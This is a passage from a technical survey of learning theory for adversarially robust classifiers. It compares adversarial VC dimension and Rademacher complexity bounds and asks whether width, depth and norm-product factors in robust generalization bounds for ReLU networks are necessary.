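For halfspaces and any bounded $p$-norm ball, Cullina and colleagues prove that the adversarial VC dimension is again $d+1$. The proof uses the signed distances from the examples to the boundary of the halfspace, measured in the attack's norm and positive on the correct side. With $\epsilon=1$, a robust error occurs when the signed distance is at most 1. If the weights are scaled correctly, these distances are linear in the $d+1$ parameters of the halfspace, so for $n$ examples the vectors of distances span a subspace $U$ of dimension at most $d+1$. If $n>d+1$, some nonzero vector $v$ is orthogonal to $U$, and we can choose its sign so that its entries have a non-negative sum. Subtracting 1 from every distance then gives a vector whose product with $v$ is zero or negative. That vector cannot have the same sign pattern as $v$, so no halfspace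 makes robust errors on exactly the examples where $v$ is zero or negative.

The robust zero-one losses of halfspaces have complexity of order at most $\sqrt{(d+1)/n}$ at every radius, even where the ARC of the margins is far larger. The common shift that adds $T$ to the ARC of the margins does not increase the complexity of these losses. For linear classifiers, the growth of ARC with $\epsilon\sqrt d$ therefore reflects the size of the margins, not an increase in the number of error patterns the class can produce.

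An adversary that can perturb inputs without limit in some directions lowers the VC dimension of halfspaces. If it can change a fixed set of $k$ of the $d$ coordinates arbitrarily, the adversarial VC dimension is $d+1-k$ instead of $d+1$, because only halfspaces that ignore those coordinates can ever be robustly correct.

Cullina and colleagues also construct a class with VC dimension 1 and adversarial VC dimension at least $d$. The inputs are the integer vectors $\mathbb Z^d$. Each classifier outputs $+1$ at a single point $z$ and $-1$ everywhere else, so the class cannot shatter two points. The adversary may change each coordinate by at most 1. Take $d$ examples labeled $-1$, where the $i$-th has $-1$ in coordinate $i$ and $1$ in the others, and let $z$ range over the vectors of zeros and ones. The adversary can move example $i$ to $z$ exactly when $z_i=0$, so every pattern of errors on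 the $d$ examples occurs for some $z$. Without an adversary, all these classifiers output $-1$ on every example, so their standard complexity on this sample is 0. The ARC of their zero-one losses is $1/2$. Both values are the same as for the dips.

### An unbounded gap in fixed dimension

The gap in that construction grows with the input dimension. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) obtain an unbounded gap in a space of fixed dimension. They choose $m$ points $x_1,\dots,x_m$ whose perturbation balls do not overlap. For each string $b$ of $m$ bits, they build one classifier $h_b$ as follows.

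1. For every $i$ with $b_i=1$, pick a point in the ball around $x_i$ that is neither $x_i$ itself nor a point already used for another string.
2. Let $h_b$ output $-1$ at the picked points and $+1$ everywhere else.

If every example has label $+1$, then $h_b$ makes a robust error at $x_i$ exactly when $b_i=1$. The $2^m$ classifiers produce all $2^m$ error patterns, so the class of robust losses has VC dimension at least $m$. The class of classifiers has VC dimension at most 1 because it shatters no pair of points. Two points picked for the same string always receive the same label, and two points picked for different strings never both receive $-1$.

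The fresh points keep the VC dimension low. In the example with dips, all functions that dip beside $x_i$ do so at the same point, $x_i+\epsilon$. When thresholded at $-1/2$, these functions shatter the $n$ points where dips can occur, so their VC dimension is at least $n$. Continuous functions need much steeper slopes to avoid this. On a line, each ball has to contain $2^{m-1}$ separate dips, so dips of depth 1 need a slope of about $2^{m-1}/\epsilon$, compared with $1/\epsilon$ for shared dips. The construction with fresh points is therefore much further from any norm-bounded network class than the one with shared dips.

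Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for all $m$ into one class whose VC dimension is still at most 1, but whose robust losses have infinite VC dimension. No learner that must output a function from this class can learn it robustly. Learners that may output other functions can succeed whenever the class has finite VC dimension. Judging by its title, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) shows that a sample size linear in that dimension is enough.

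Montasser and colleagues also give an example where adversarial complexity is lower than standard complexity. On an infinite set of inputs, the class of all classifiers has infinite VC dimension. If the adversary may replace any input with any other, a classifier that uses both labels makes a robust error on every example, so only the two constant classifiers can be robustly correct on any example. The robust loss class then has three members, too few to shatter two examples. The triangle waves show the same gap with a bounded perturbation radius. Their signs shatter arbitrarily large sets of points, but their robust zero-one losses all equal 1.

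## Whether the width factor is necessary

The linear functions used to prove the lower bounds on ARC need only one or two neurons per layer, so these bounds have no width factor. But the upper bound of Xiao and colleagues, for Frobenius norm limits $M_1,\dots,M_l$ and a Euclidean attack, contains the factor $h\sqrt{l\log l}$.

Without an adversary, the factor $h$ is unnecessary. For ReLU networks with the same limits, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir proved in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2018) that the standard complexity is at most of order

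$$\frac{B\sqrt l\,\prod_jM_j}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

At $\epsilon=0$ the adversarial and standard classes are the same, so the adversarial bound is too large by a factor of at least $h\sqrt{\log l}$, which is about 1,500 for $l=10$ layers of width $h=1{,}000$.

This affects how Xiao and colleagues explain poor robust generalization. They collect the factors of each bound that do not depend on training into constants, $C_{adv}$ and $C_{std}$, and attribute part of the robust gap to $C_{adv}$ being larger. Nearly all of the difference between the constants is the width factor, which is an artefact of the proof at $\epsilon=0$ and may be one at larger radii. Comparing the two upper bounds therefore gives no evidence that ARC exceeds the standard complexity.

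### Translating between the $l_1$ and Frobenius norms

*Bridging the Gap* seems to have removed the factor already, since width appears in its bound only inside a logarithm. But it limits the spectral and entrywise $l_1$ norms instead of the Frobenius norm. An $h\times h$ matrix has $h^2$ entries, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$\sum_{i,k}|W_{ik}|\le h\,\|W\|_F,$$

with equality when all entries have the same absolute value. A class with only Frobenius limits contains such matrices. To cover the whole class, we have to allow $l_1$ norms up to $a_j=hM_j$ and spectral norms up to $s_j=M_j$. The bound then contains $h\,l^{3/2}$, which is no better in width than $h\sqrt{l\log l}$ and worse in depth.

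The table compares two matrices of width 1,000 and Frobenius norm 1. The last two rows are for ten identical layers and leave out constants, logarithms of the width, and factors that both bounds share.

| | Every entry $1/1000$ | One entry 1, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 1 | 1 |
| Spectral norm | 1 | 1 |
| Entrywise $l_1$ norm | 1,000 | 1 |
| Size factor in *Bridging the Gap* | 31,600 | 32 |
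| Size factor in the Frobenius bound | 4,800 | 4,800 |

Giving the entries of the spread-out matrix random signs leaves its Frobenius and $l_1$ norms unchanged but lowers its spectral norm to about 0.06. The product of ten spectral norms is then about $10^{-12}$, and the bound from *Bridging the Gap* becomes smaller than the Frobenius bound by a factor of around ten billion. Either bound can be better for a particular network, but *Bridging the Gap* doesn't close the gap for the class of networks with bounded Frobenius norms.

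Trained layers tend to resemble the spread-out matrix. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, trained two-layer networks with 64 to 32,768 hidden neurons on unperturbed images. They found that the $l_1$-type terms in earlier bounds grew with the number of neurons, and they attribute this to the learned hidden layers being dense. The Frobenius norm of the hidden layer eventually grew with the number of neurons too, mainly because of the random initial weights.

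### Reducing the factor under Frobenius limits

At realistic sample sizes, two known results already give a much smaller bound on ARC. Chu's bound on the difference between ARC and standard complexity is $\epsilon\prod_jM_j/\gamma$ for a Euclidean attack. Adding it to the bound of Golowich and colleagues gives, up to constants,

$$\frac{\prod_jM_j}{\gamma}\Big(B\sqrt{\frac ln}+\epsilon\Big).$$

The bracket is about 2.1 for ten layers, 50,000 CIFAR-10 images of typical norm 28, and the usual attack, which can move an image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. The corresponding part of the Frobenius bound, with $h=3{,}072$, is about 2,000. Because of the second term, the Frobenius bound would become the smaller one, but only at tens of billions of images.

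The width factor therefore matters mainly for the rate $1/\sqrt n$, and a change to the proof reduces the factor here too. Xiao and colleagues cover each layer's matrices in Frobenius norm. But replacing $W$ by $W'$ changes the layer's output by at most the spectral norm of $W-W'$ times the length of the input, so a cover in spectral norm is enough, and it can be much smaller.

1. If $\|W\|_F\le M$, the squared singular values of $W$ sum to at most $M^2$, so the $(r+1)$-th singular value is at most $M/\sqrt{r+1}$. Keeping only the $r$ largest changes $W$ by at most that much in spectral norm.
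2. For accuracy $t$, a rank of about $4M^2/t^2$ therefore suffices. Since a matrix of rank $r$ has only about $2rh$ free parameters, the log-size of the cover is of order $(hM^2/t^2)\log(M/t)$ instead of $h^2\log(M/t)$.

The matrix $W'$ depends on $W$ alone, so the lemma on intermediate adversarial examples applies as before. Giving each layer an equal share of the error and applying Dudley's integral yields, up to logarithms,

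$$\mathcal R_S(\tilde{\mathcal L})\lesssim\frac{\tilde B\,\sqrt h\;l^{3/2}\prod_jM_j}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

The new bound reduces the width factor from $h$ to $\sqrt h$ but has a larger depth factor. (As before, $h$ is at least $d$.) It is an improvement only for very wide networks. With constants and logarithms included, a ten-layer network needs a width of more than roughly ten thousand for the new bound to be smaller.

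For two-layer networks, the width factor can be removed entirely. We write the network as $f(x)=\sum_ju_j\rho(w_j\cdot x)$. Under Frobenius limits, $\sum_j|u_j|\,\|w_j\|$ is at most $M=M_1M_2$. We then draw $k$ neurons at random, with probabilities proportional to $|u_j|\,\|w_j\|$, and average them with the right signs and scale. The proof of Maurey's lemma uses the same random draw, but on matrix entries instead of neurons.

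At one fixed input the average is off by about $M\tilde B/\sqrt k$, but an adversary can pick the input after the draw, so we need the largest error over all inputs of length up to $\tilde B$. The swapping argument puts random signs $\sigma_t$ in front of the drawn neurons, and the contraction inequality removes the ReLU. What remains is linear in $x$, so the expected largest error is at most

$$\frac{4M\tilde B}{k}\,\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^k\sigma_tv_t\Big\|_2\le\frac{4M\tilde B}{\sqrt k},$$

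where the $v_t$ are the unit vectors along the drawn $w_j$. This depends on neither $h$ nor $d$.

Every network in the class, however wide, is therefore within $\zeta/2$ of one with about $64M^2\tilde B^2/\zeta^2$ neurons, at every input the adversary could choose. Covering the weights of these smaller networks takes a log-size of order $dM^2\tilde B^2/\zeta^2$, and the bound on ARC becomes

$$\frac{\tilde B\,\sqrt d\,M_1M_2}{\gamma\sqrt n}$$

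up to logarithms. The earlier two-layer bounds had $\sqrt{dh}$ in place of $\sqrt d$. For deeper networks, these arguments leave open whether the remaining $\sqrt h$ is necessary at the rate $1/\sqrt n$.

### Spectral limits

If only the spectral norms have limits, width matters even without an adversary. Neyshabur and colleagues consider two-layer ReLU networks with spectral limits $s_1$ on the hidden layer and $s_2$ on the output weights. For $h=d\le n$, they prove that some dataset has standard complexity of at least order

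$$\frac{s_1s_2\sqrt h\,\|X\|_F}{n}.$$

Earlier lower bounds for scalar outputs had only the product $s_1s_2$, which linear functions already attain.

A small construction shows how the extra $\sqrt h$ arises with ReLU. Let the inputs be $Be_1,\dots,Be_h$, the coordinate vectors scaled to length $B$, each repeated $n/h$ times. Let $F$ be an orthogonal matrix whose entries are all $\pm1/\sqrt h$, with at least half of each column positive. Such matrices exist whenever $h$ is a power of 2. For any subset $A$ of the coordinates, we build a network as follows.

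1. The hidden matrix is $s_1F$ with the columns outside $A$ set to zero. Its spectral norm is at most $s_1$.
2. Every output weight equals $s_2/\sqrt h$.
3. For $k$ in $A$, at least half of the neurons output $s_1B/\sqrt h$ at $Be_k$, so the network outputs at least $s_1s_2B/2$. For $k$ outside $A$ it outputs 0.

If the identity replaced ReLU, the negative entries would cancel the positive ones. A linear function of norm $s_1s_2$ can attain a value of at most $s_1s_2B/\sqrt h$ on all $h$ inputs simultaneously. For each draw of the random signs, let $A$ contain the coordinates whose signs have a positive sum. By Khintchine's inequality, the standard complexity is then at least $s_1s_2B\sqrt h/(4\sqrt2\sqrt n)$.

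The Frobenius norm of the hidden matrix can be as large as $s_1\sqrt h$. Under a Frobenius limit we would have to shrink the matrix by a factor of $\sqrt h$, and the gain would disappear.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, use a similar effect with random matrices. A random $h\times h$ matrix with entries $\pm1/\sqrt h$ has a spectral norm below some constant on average, but replacing each entry by its absolute value raises the norm to $\sqrt h$. Because the Rademacher complexity of margins can overstate that of bounded losses, they instead count how many points the class can shatter with margin $\gamma$, meaning that it can put the outputs at least $\gamma$ above or $\gamma$ below a common threshold in every pattern. For ReLU the number is at least of order

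$$\frac{(s_1s_2B)^2\,h}{\gamma^2},$$

provided this exceeds a constant times $1+s_1^2+h$ and the input dimension is large enough, at least a certain polynomial in the other quantities. The number of samples needed to learn, whatever the distribution, grows at least as fast. The dimension can be far larger than $h$ in this theorem, so the extra factor belongs to the width and not to the dimension.

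Vardi and colleagues prove that if the hidden layer's Frobenius norm is at most $M_1$, about $(M_1s_2B/\gamma)^2$ samples suffice at any width, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof works for any activation that has bounded slope and is 0 at 0, while Golowich and colleagues' proof requires activations that scale with their input, as ReLU does.

The spectral lower bound for width also has exceptions, because it needs an activation with a kink at 0. For activations whose Taylor series converges fast enough, Vardi and colleagues prove a width-free bound from spectral norms alone, but this bound becomes very large when the activation closely approximates ReLU. For ReLU smoothed with a sharpness parameter $r$, the bound contains $e^{(rs_1B)^2}$, which is about $10^{43}$ when $r=10$ and $s_1B=1$.

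Convolutional networks are a more practical exception. All neurons of a convolutional layer share one small filter, so the layer cannot implement the matrices used in these constructions. For one convolutional layer followed by a linear layer, $h$ is replaced in the sample requirement by the largest number of patches that contain any single input coordinate. For a $3\times3$ filter that moves one pixel at a time, this number is 9, regardless of image size. These theorems cover only unperturbed inputs.

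### Carrying the lower bound to a positive radius

Both lower bounds for width concern unperturbed inputs, so they hold for ARC at $\epsilon=0$. A lower bound at $\epsilon=0$ does not by itself imply one at larger radii, as the triangle waves show.

Norm limits rule out such a sudden change at small radii. A Euclidean attack can lower an output by at most $\epsilon s_1s_2$, so ARC is at least the standard complexity minus $\epsilon s_1s_2$. In the construction with coordinate vectors, this inequality preserves half of the lower bound for radii up to about $0.09B\sqrt{h/n}$. This range shrinks as $n$ grows, so the argument eventually fails for a fixed radius.

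The construction itself survives much larger radii. Let every label be $+1$. For $k$ outside $A$, the network outputs 0 at $Be_k$, and no input gives it a negative output, so the worst-case margin is still exactly 0. For $k$ in $A$, the adversary can lower the margin from at least $s_1s_2B/2$ to no less than $s_1s_2(B/2-\epsilon)$. Repeating the calculation gives, for every $\epsilon<B/2$,

$$\mathcal R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\ge\frac{s_1s_2\,(B-2\epsilon)\sqrt h}{4\sqrt2\,\sqrt n}.$$

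An attack with a radius of a quarter of the input norm only halves the lower bound, for any $n$ that is a multiple of $h$. For the attack with $p=\infty$, the radius to substitute is $\epsilon\sqrt d$. A lower bound carries over to the adversarial setting when the functions used to prove it still differ by a comparable amount after each is evaluated at its own worst-case input. The waves do not, because the attack gives all of them the same margin.

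The same effect appears in the losses. Choose $s_1s_2=2\gamma/(B-2\epsilon)$, which does not depend on the width. The worst-case margins are then at least $\gamma$ on $A$ and exactly 0 elsewhere, so the robust ramp losses are 0 on $A$ and 1 elsewhere. Suppose new data are drawn uniformly from the $h$ coordinate vectors, with all labels $+1$, and let $A$ be the set of those in the training sample. The network has robust training loss 0 and expected robust loss at least $1-n/h$. With ten times as many neurons and coordinates as samples, the robust gap is at least 0.9.

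A bound on the robust gap therefore cannot be both valid and informative here if it uses only spectral norms, input norms, the margin, the radius and $n$. It has to contain the width, the dimension or a stronger norm. The dimension alone does not produce the effect, since without an adversary, a single ReLU neuron on the same inputs has complexity at most $2s_1s_2B/\sqrt n$.

The construction extends to deeper networks if the middle layers are identity matrices, a choice Neyshabur and colleagues suggest for their own bound. The proof that counts weights also gives $h\sqrt{l\log l}$ under spectral limits, so under these limits the true dependence on width lies between $\sqrt h$ and $h$ when $h=d$.

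### The width needed to fit data robustly

A different kind of theorem gives a lower bound on the width a network needs to fit its training data robustly at all. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) study how large a ReLU network must be to give the correct label throughout a ball around every training point. The difficulty depends on the ratio $\theta$ (written $\rho$ in the paper) of the balls' radius to half the smallest distance between differently labeled points. At $\theta=1$, two balls with different labels touch.

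For every $n$ and $d$ they construct a dataset that forces the first hidden layer to have at least

$$\theta^2\min\{n-1,\,d\}$$

neurons. For $n=d+1$ the data are the $d$ coordinate vectors $e_j$, with one label, and the origin, with the other. Half the smallest distance is $1/2$, so the balls have radius $\theta/2$.

1. If the first layer's matrix $W$ maps a point near $e_j$ and a point near the origin to the same vector, no later layer can tell them apart. The difference between two such points must therefore lie outside the null space of $W$.
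2. These differences fill a ball of radius $\theta$ around $e_j$, so every $e_j$ is at least $\theta$ away from the null space.
3. The squared distances from the $d$ coordinate vectors to the null space sum to the rank of $W$, which is at most the number $m$ of neurons. The smallest distance is at most $\sqrt{m/d}$, and so $m\ge\theta^2d$.

For CIFAR-10 images, $d=3{,}072$, so with more data points than dimensions, $\theta=0.5$ requires 768 neurons in the first layer and $\theta=0.9$ requires 2,489. Adding layers cannot help, because they cannot recover information that the first layer has discarded. Kim and colleagues also prove that a width of order $\theta^2d$, up to logarithmic factors, is always enough, so the required width is known up to those factors when there are more data points than dimensions.

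The number of parameters must be at least of order

$$\big(\theta^2\min\{n,d\}+1\big)d+\min\Big\{\frac1{\sqrt{1-\theta^2}},\sqrt d\Big\}\sqrt n.$$

The first term counts the weights into the first hidden layer, about 2.4 million in the example with 768 neurons. The second term comes from a VC-dimension argument. Fitting only the points, without the balls around them, takes about $\sqrt n$ parameters, and robust fitting takes no more than that, up to logarithmic factors, if $\theta\le1/(5n\sqrt d)$. For 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 size, the ratio $\theta$ must therefore be below $10^{-7}$. The upper and lower bounds on the parameter count still differ for $\theta$ between this range and values close to 1.

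These results concern the smallest network that can fit some dataset, whereas ARC measures how much the outputs of networks of a given size can vary on a dataset. A large required width therefore does not imply that an ARC bound needs a width factor. For example, two-layer networks with Frobenius limits may need thousands of neurons to fit the coordinate vectors robustly, but their ARC still has a bound that does not depend on width.

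The required width affects what a width-dependent bound can certify. On the dataset of coordinate vectors, any network with zero robust training error has at least $\theta^2d$ neurons, so a factor of $h$ in the bound is at least $\theta^2d$. The difficulty of fitting data robustly affects width-free bounds only through the norms. If the smallest distance between data points is $2r$, two balls with different labels can be as close as $2r(1-\theta)$. A network with margin $\gamma$ on both then has a slope of at least $\gamma/(r(1-\theta))$, so the product of the norms must be at least this large.

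### Networks of exponential size

Classifying new data robustly can require a far larger network than classifying the training data robustly. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022), Li, Jin and colleagues prove that for some well-separated data, the robust test error of every ReLU network stays above a constant unless the number of parameters grows exponentially with $d$. This can happen even when the two classes are linearly separable and ordinary classification is easy. A moderately large network suffices for high robust accuracy on the training set. If the data lie on a surface of lower dimension $k$, a size exponential in $k$ is enough, and they show that some exponential dependence on $k$ is unavoidable.

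On such data, moderately large networks that fit the training set have a robust gap of at least a constant. Every valid bound for these networks must be at least that large, with or without a width factor. No smaller network does well on new data either, so the gap does not come from using too many neurons.

A network without bias terms outputs 0 at the origin, so it can reach margin $\gamma$ only if $\tilde B\prod_jM_j\ge\gamma$. The bound of Xiao and colleagues is then at least a constant times the square root of the number of weights divided by $n$. With the exponentially many weights needed to do well, this bound is vacuous unless the sample is exponentially large too. A width-free bound could avoid this if networks with small enough norms solve the problem, but the theorem of Li and colleagues bounds only the network's size and does not settle how large the norms must be.

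## Whether the depth factor and the product of norms are necessary

The upper bounds on ARC depend on depth through an explicit factor and through the product of the layer norms, $M_1\cdots M_l$. The explicit factor is $\sqrt{l\log l}$ in the theorem of Xiao and colleagues and $l^{3/2}$ in *Bridging the Gap*. For 19 layers of norm 2, the product is 524,288, while $\sqrt{l\log l}$ is about 7.5 and $l^{3/2}$ is about 83. Adding a twentieth layer of norm 2 doubles the product but raises $\sqrt{l\log l}$ by only 3.5 percent.

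For the margins of ReLU networks, the ARC is exactly proportional to the product of the norm limits. Positive factors pass through ReLU unchanged, so raising all 19 norm limits of a class from 1 to 2 multiplies each of its functions by 2^19 = 524,288. The adversary chooses the same perturbations for a function and its positive multiples, so the ARC grows by the same factor. The remaining question is how the ARC of the class with unit norms depends on depth.

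Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of all squared weights, limits the product of layer norms only indirectly. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) prove in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* that under a limit on the overall norm, the sample size needed for learning can grow exponentially with depth. The product causes this growth, which lasts only while a typical layer norm is well above 1. If the squared weights sum to 76, the largest product is 524,288 for 19 layers and about 1.2 million for 28, but only 1 for 76 layers.

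### Peeling one layer at a time

On unperturbed inputs, layer peeling bounds the complexity of $l$ layers by that of $l-1$ layers. Let $g$ be the network up to the last activation. The last matrix multiplies every hidden vector, so we can take it out of the signed sum:

$$\sum_i\sigma_iW_l\,\rho(g(x_i))=W_l\sum_i\sigma_i\,\rho(g(x_i))\le M_l\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_i\,\rho(g(x_i))\Big\|_2.$$

The contraction inequality then removes $\rho$. This adds a factor of 2, because the norm can be large when the sum points in either direction. Width adds no factor when the Frobenius norms are bounded. For ReLU, the norm on the right is largest when the matrix below puts all its weight into a single row, so adding neurons does not increase the maximum.

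Neyshabur and colleagues repeat this step down to the first layer and obtain a factor of $2^{l-1}$ in addition to the product of norms. At 19 layers that factor is 262,144.

Golowich and colleagues avoid most of this cost by peeling inside an exponential. For any $\lambda>0$, the signed sum $Z$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E\sup Z\le\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb E\sup e^{\lambda Z}.$$

Each peeled layer still contributes a factor of 2, but now inside the logarithm, so $l$ layers add $l\ln2/\lambda$ instead of multiplying the bound by $2^l$. The inputs that remain at the end contribute a term that grows with $\lambda$. The best choice of $\lambda$ balances the two terms and gives

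$$\frac{B\prod_jM_j}{\sqrt n}\big(\sqrt{2l\ln2}+1\big).$$

The bracketed factor is about 6.1 for 19 layers. A function that grows faster than the exponential would reduce it further, but Golowich and colleagues point out that the average of such a function over the random signs is hard to control.

If the product of norms stays constant, a bound with a depth factor of $l^{3/2}$ becomes trivial at around $n^{1/3}$ layers, which is about 37 layers for $n = 50{,}000$ samples. With a factor of $\sqrt l$, the bound becomes trivial only at around $n$ layers.

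### When the remaining $\sqrt l$ disappears

No known norm-based lower bound contains a depth factor, and the one from Xiao and colleagues has no width factor either. For standard losses and networks with bounded Frobenius norms, Golowich and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $B\prod_jM_j/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. For networks with more than one layer, their construction requires an activation that does not act on each coordinate separately, so it does not cover ReLU.

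They also give a simple reason to doubt that depth matters. A ReLU network with one neuron per layer computes the same functions as a single ReLU neuron whose norm is the product of the layers' norms, so its complexity does not depend on the number of layers. To extend this to wider networks, they assume that the product of the spectral norms is at least some $\Gamma$.

1. The ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm is at least 1 in every layer, and equals 1 only for a matrix of rank one. These ratios multiply to at most $\prod_jM_j/\Gamma$, so one of the first $r$ layers has a ratio of at most $(\prod_jM_j/\Gamma)^{1/r}$.
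2. For large $r$ this ratio is close to 1, and replacing the matrix by one of rank one changes the outputs by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt r$.
3. A rank-one matrix passes on a single number. All later layers together then act as a function of one variable with bounded slope, and the complexity this adds does not depend on how many layers there are.

Only the first $r$ layers now count, and they contribute about $\sqrt{r/n}$. Balancing this against $1/\sqrt r$ gives $r\approx\sqrt n$ and a bound of order

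$$\frac{B\prod_jM_j}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{(\log n)^{3/4}\sqrt{\log(\prod_jM_j/\Gamma)}}{n^{1/4}}.$$

This bound no longer depends explicitly on depth, but it shrinks much more slowly with $n$. With 50,000 samples, and ignoring constants, it is smaller than the $\sqrt{l/n}$ version only for networks with more than about 8,000 layers, even if the last logarithm is 1. If every layer has the same ratio above 1, that logarithm grows in proportion to $l$, and the bound regains a factor of $\sqrt l$.

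A later refinement covers exactly those networks. Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, gives each layer a spectral limit $s_j$ as well as a Frobenius limit $M_j$ and proves the bound

$$\frac{15B\prod_jM_j}{\sqrt n}\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}R_j\Big)^{1/2},\qquad R_j=\prod_{k\le j}\frac{s_k}{M_k},\quad R_0=1.$$

The proof applies the exponential argument to successive blocks of layers. After $j$ layers, the product of spectral norms bounds the size of the outputs. The signed sum therefore fluctuates less than the Frobenius norms would imply, and the later blocks add less to the bound.

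If each spectral limit is half the Frobenius limit, as for a matrix with four equal singular values, the sum is below 2 at any depth. Because of its constant of 15, this bound is then smaller than the older one only beyond about 300 layers. If the two limits are equal, the sum is $l$ and the bound again contains the factor $\sqrt l$, so these results don't settle whether that factor is necessary for classes with Frobenius limits alone.

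Sellke says Golowich and colleagues proved that some dependence on depth is unavoidable when only the spectral norms are limited. However, the lower bound in their preprint has a factor of $\sqrt h$, where $h$ is the width, and no factor for depth. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) requires a limit on the Frobenius norm of only the first layer, and limits on the spectral norms of the others. Its bound does not depend on width or input dimension, and if the depth is constant, it does not depend on network size at all.

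### The step that fails under attack

With an adversary, the signed sum contains the worst inputs $x_i^*$, which depend on $W_l$ and $g$ together. We can still take $W_l$ out and bound its norm by $M_l$, which leaves

$$M_l\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_i\,\rho\big(g(x_i^*(W_l,g))\big)\Big\|_2.$$

Here the recursion stops, because $W_l$ still determines where we evaluate $g$.

Changing only the last layer can change the hidden vector at the worst input. Suppose the single input is $0.2$ with label $+1$, the radius is $0.5$, and the hidden layer computes $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(-x)$. With output weights $(-1,0)$, the worst input is $0.7$ and the hidden vector is $(0.7,0)$. With output weights $(0,-1)$, the worst input is $-0.3$ and the hidden vector is $(0,0.3)$.

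Peeling also fails for networks with the identity activation, because their worst inputs depend on all the matrices. But under Frobenius limits, these networks compute exactly the linear functions of norm at most $\prod_jM_j$, so for a given product their ARC doesn't depend on depth. The failure of peeling is therefore not evidence for a depth factor.

Peeling can even work for ReLU if we give the adversary more freedom than it really has, by letting every input move anywhere in its ball independently of the network. The possible hidden vectors then form a fixed set, and both the contraction inequality and the exponential argument apply to fixed sets. At the end, the inputs can line up with the random signs, which adds at most $n\epsilon$ to the length of their signed sum under a Euclidean attack. Up to constants, the resulting bound on the ARC of the margins is the sum of Chu's bound and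 the standard one. Its dependence on depth is no worse than without an adversary, but the radius term still lacks the factor $1/\sqrt n$. Getting that factor requires working with the true worst inputs, and there the proof by Xiao and colleagues introduces a factor of $h\sqrt{l\log l}$.

### The product in bounded losses

The exact dependence on the product of norms holds for margins. For bounded losses it holds only within a certain range, because their complexity never exceeds $1/2$ and so cannot keep growing with the product.

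For a lower bound, let the inputs be $k$ coordinate vectors scaled to length $B$, each repeated $n/k$ times and labeled $+1$. The attack is Euclidean with radius at most $B/(2\sqrt k)$. For each draw of the random signs, let $A$ be the set of coordinates whose signs sum to a negative number.

1. A ReLU network with one neuron per hidden layer can output $B\prod_jM_j/\sqrt k$ on $A$ and 0 elsewhere.
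2. The attack lowers all outputs on $A$ by the same amount, which is at most half of their value. It cannot push the other outputs below 0.
3. If $B\prod_jM_j\le\gamma\sqrt k$, the robust ramp loss is therefore 1 outside $A$ and at most $1-B\prod_jM_j/(2\gamma\sqrt k)$ on $A$.

Khintchine's inequality then gives, at every depth,

$$\mathcal R_S(\tilde{\mathcal L})\ge\frac{B\prod_jM_j}{4\sqrt2\,\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

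So the product of norms is necessary for robust losses too, at least for small radii and in the range that step 3 allows. In the example with 19 layers of norm 2 and $B=\gamma$, that range would require at least 275 billion distinct coordinates.

Outside the range, a bound that counts weights can replace the product by its logarithm. Let $P$ be the number of weights and $K=\tilde B\prod_jM_j/\gamma$. The cover that Xiao and colleagues construct has log-size at most $P\log(3lK/\zeta)$. Because the losses lie between 0 and 1, Dudley's integral can stop at $\zeta=1$, which gives

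$$\mathcal R_S(\tilde{\mathcal L})\le12\sqrt{\frac{P\,(\log(3lK)+1)}{n}}.$$

The published theorem has $K$ outside the square root. With $\tilde B=\gamma$, the factor in the new bound for the 19-layer example is $\sqrt{\log(3lK)+1}\approx4.3$, whereas the corresponding factor in the published theorem, $K\sqrt{\log(3l)}$, is about a million. But the new bound drops below $1/2$ only with more than about 10,000 samples per weight, so it remains above $1/2$ for networks with more weights than samples, even with $K$ inside the logarithm.

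The same mechanism probably explains a recent result for another architecture. Kouni (2025), in *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, studies networks whose layers are the steps of an iterative algorithm for reconstructing signals, such as medical scans, from incomplete measurements. All layers share one learned matrix. If the squared spectral norm of that matrix is at most $\beta$, the generalization error under attack is at most of order

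$$\sqrt{l\log(\beta(1+\epsilon))},$$

leaving out the sample size and the dimensions of the matrix. The proof shows that the output changes at a bounded rate with the matrix and then covers the set of possible matrices. A rate that grows exponentially with depth would contribute about $l$ to the log-size of such a cover, and hence $\sqrt l$ to the bound. In an ordinary network $P$ grows with $l$ as well, which gives a further factor of $\sqrt l$.

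Kouni compares this result with earlier bounds that contain $\epsilon$ times a product over the layers. The comparison with Xiao and colleagues is uneven because Kouni's attack takes a single step along the gradient of the loss rather than finding the worst input in the ball. The theorem also assumes bounded outputs and a gradient that never gets close to zero.

### Depth in networks without norm limits

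If the weights are unbounded, a depth factor is provably necessary. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, show that some ReLU networks with $P$ parameters and $l$ layers have VC dimension of at least order $P\,l\log(P/l)$. Their upper bound is of order $P\,l\log P$, so the two agree up to constants unless the number of layers is close to the number of parameters. With piecewise constant activations, the VC dimension is of order $P\log P$, with no depth factor.

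The lower bound uses bit extraction. Each input is a pair of coordinate vectors. The first selects one of $q$ numbers stored in the weights, and the second selects one of that number's $m$ binary digits, which the network outputs. With suitable stored numbers, the network can produce any labeling of the $qm$ inputs. A deeper network can read more digits, so each stored number can hold the labels of more inputs.

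This result concerns unperturbed inputs, but one extra layer carries it over to robust errors. Before anything else, replace each input coordinate $t$ by

$$2\rho(t-\tfrac14)-2\rho(t-\tfrac34),$$

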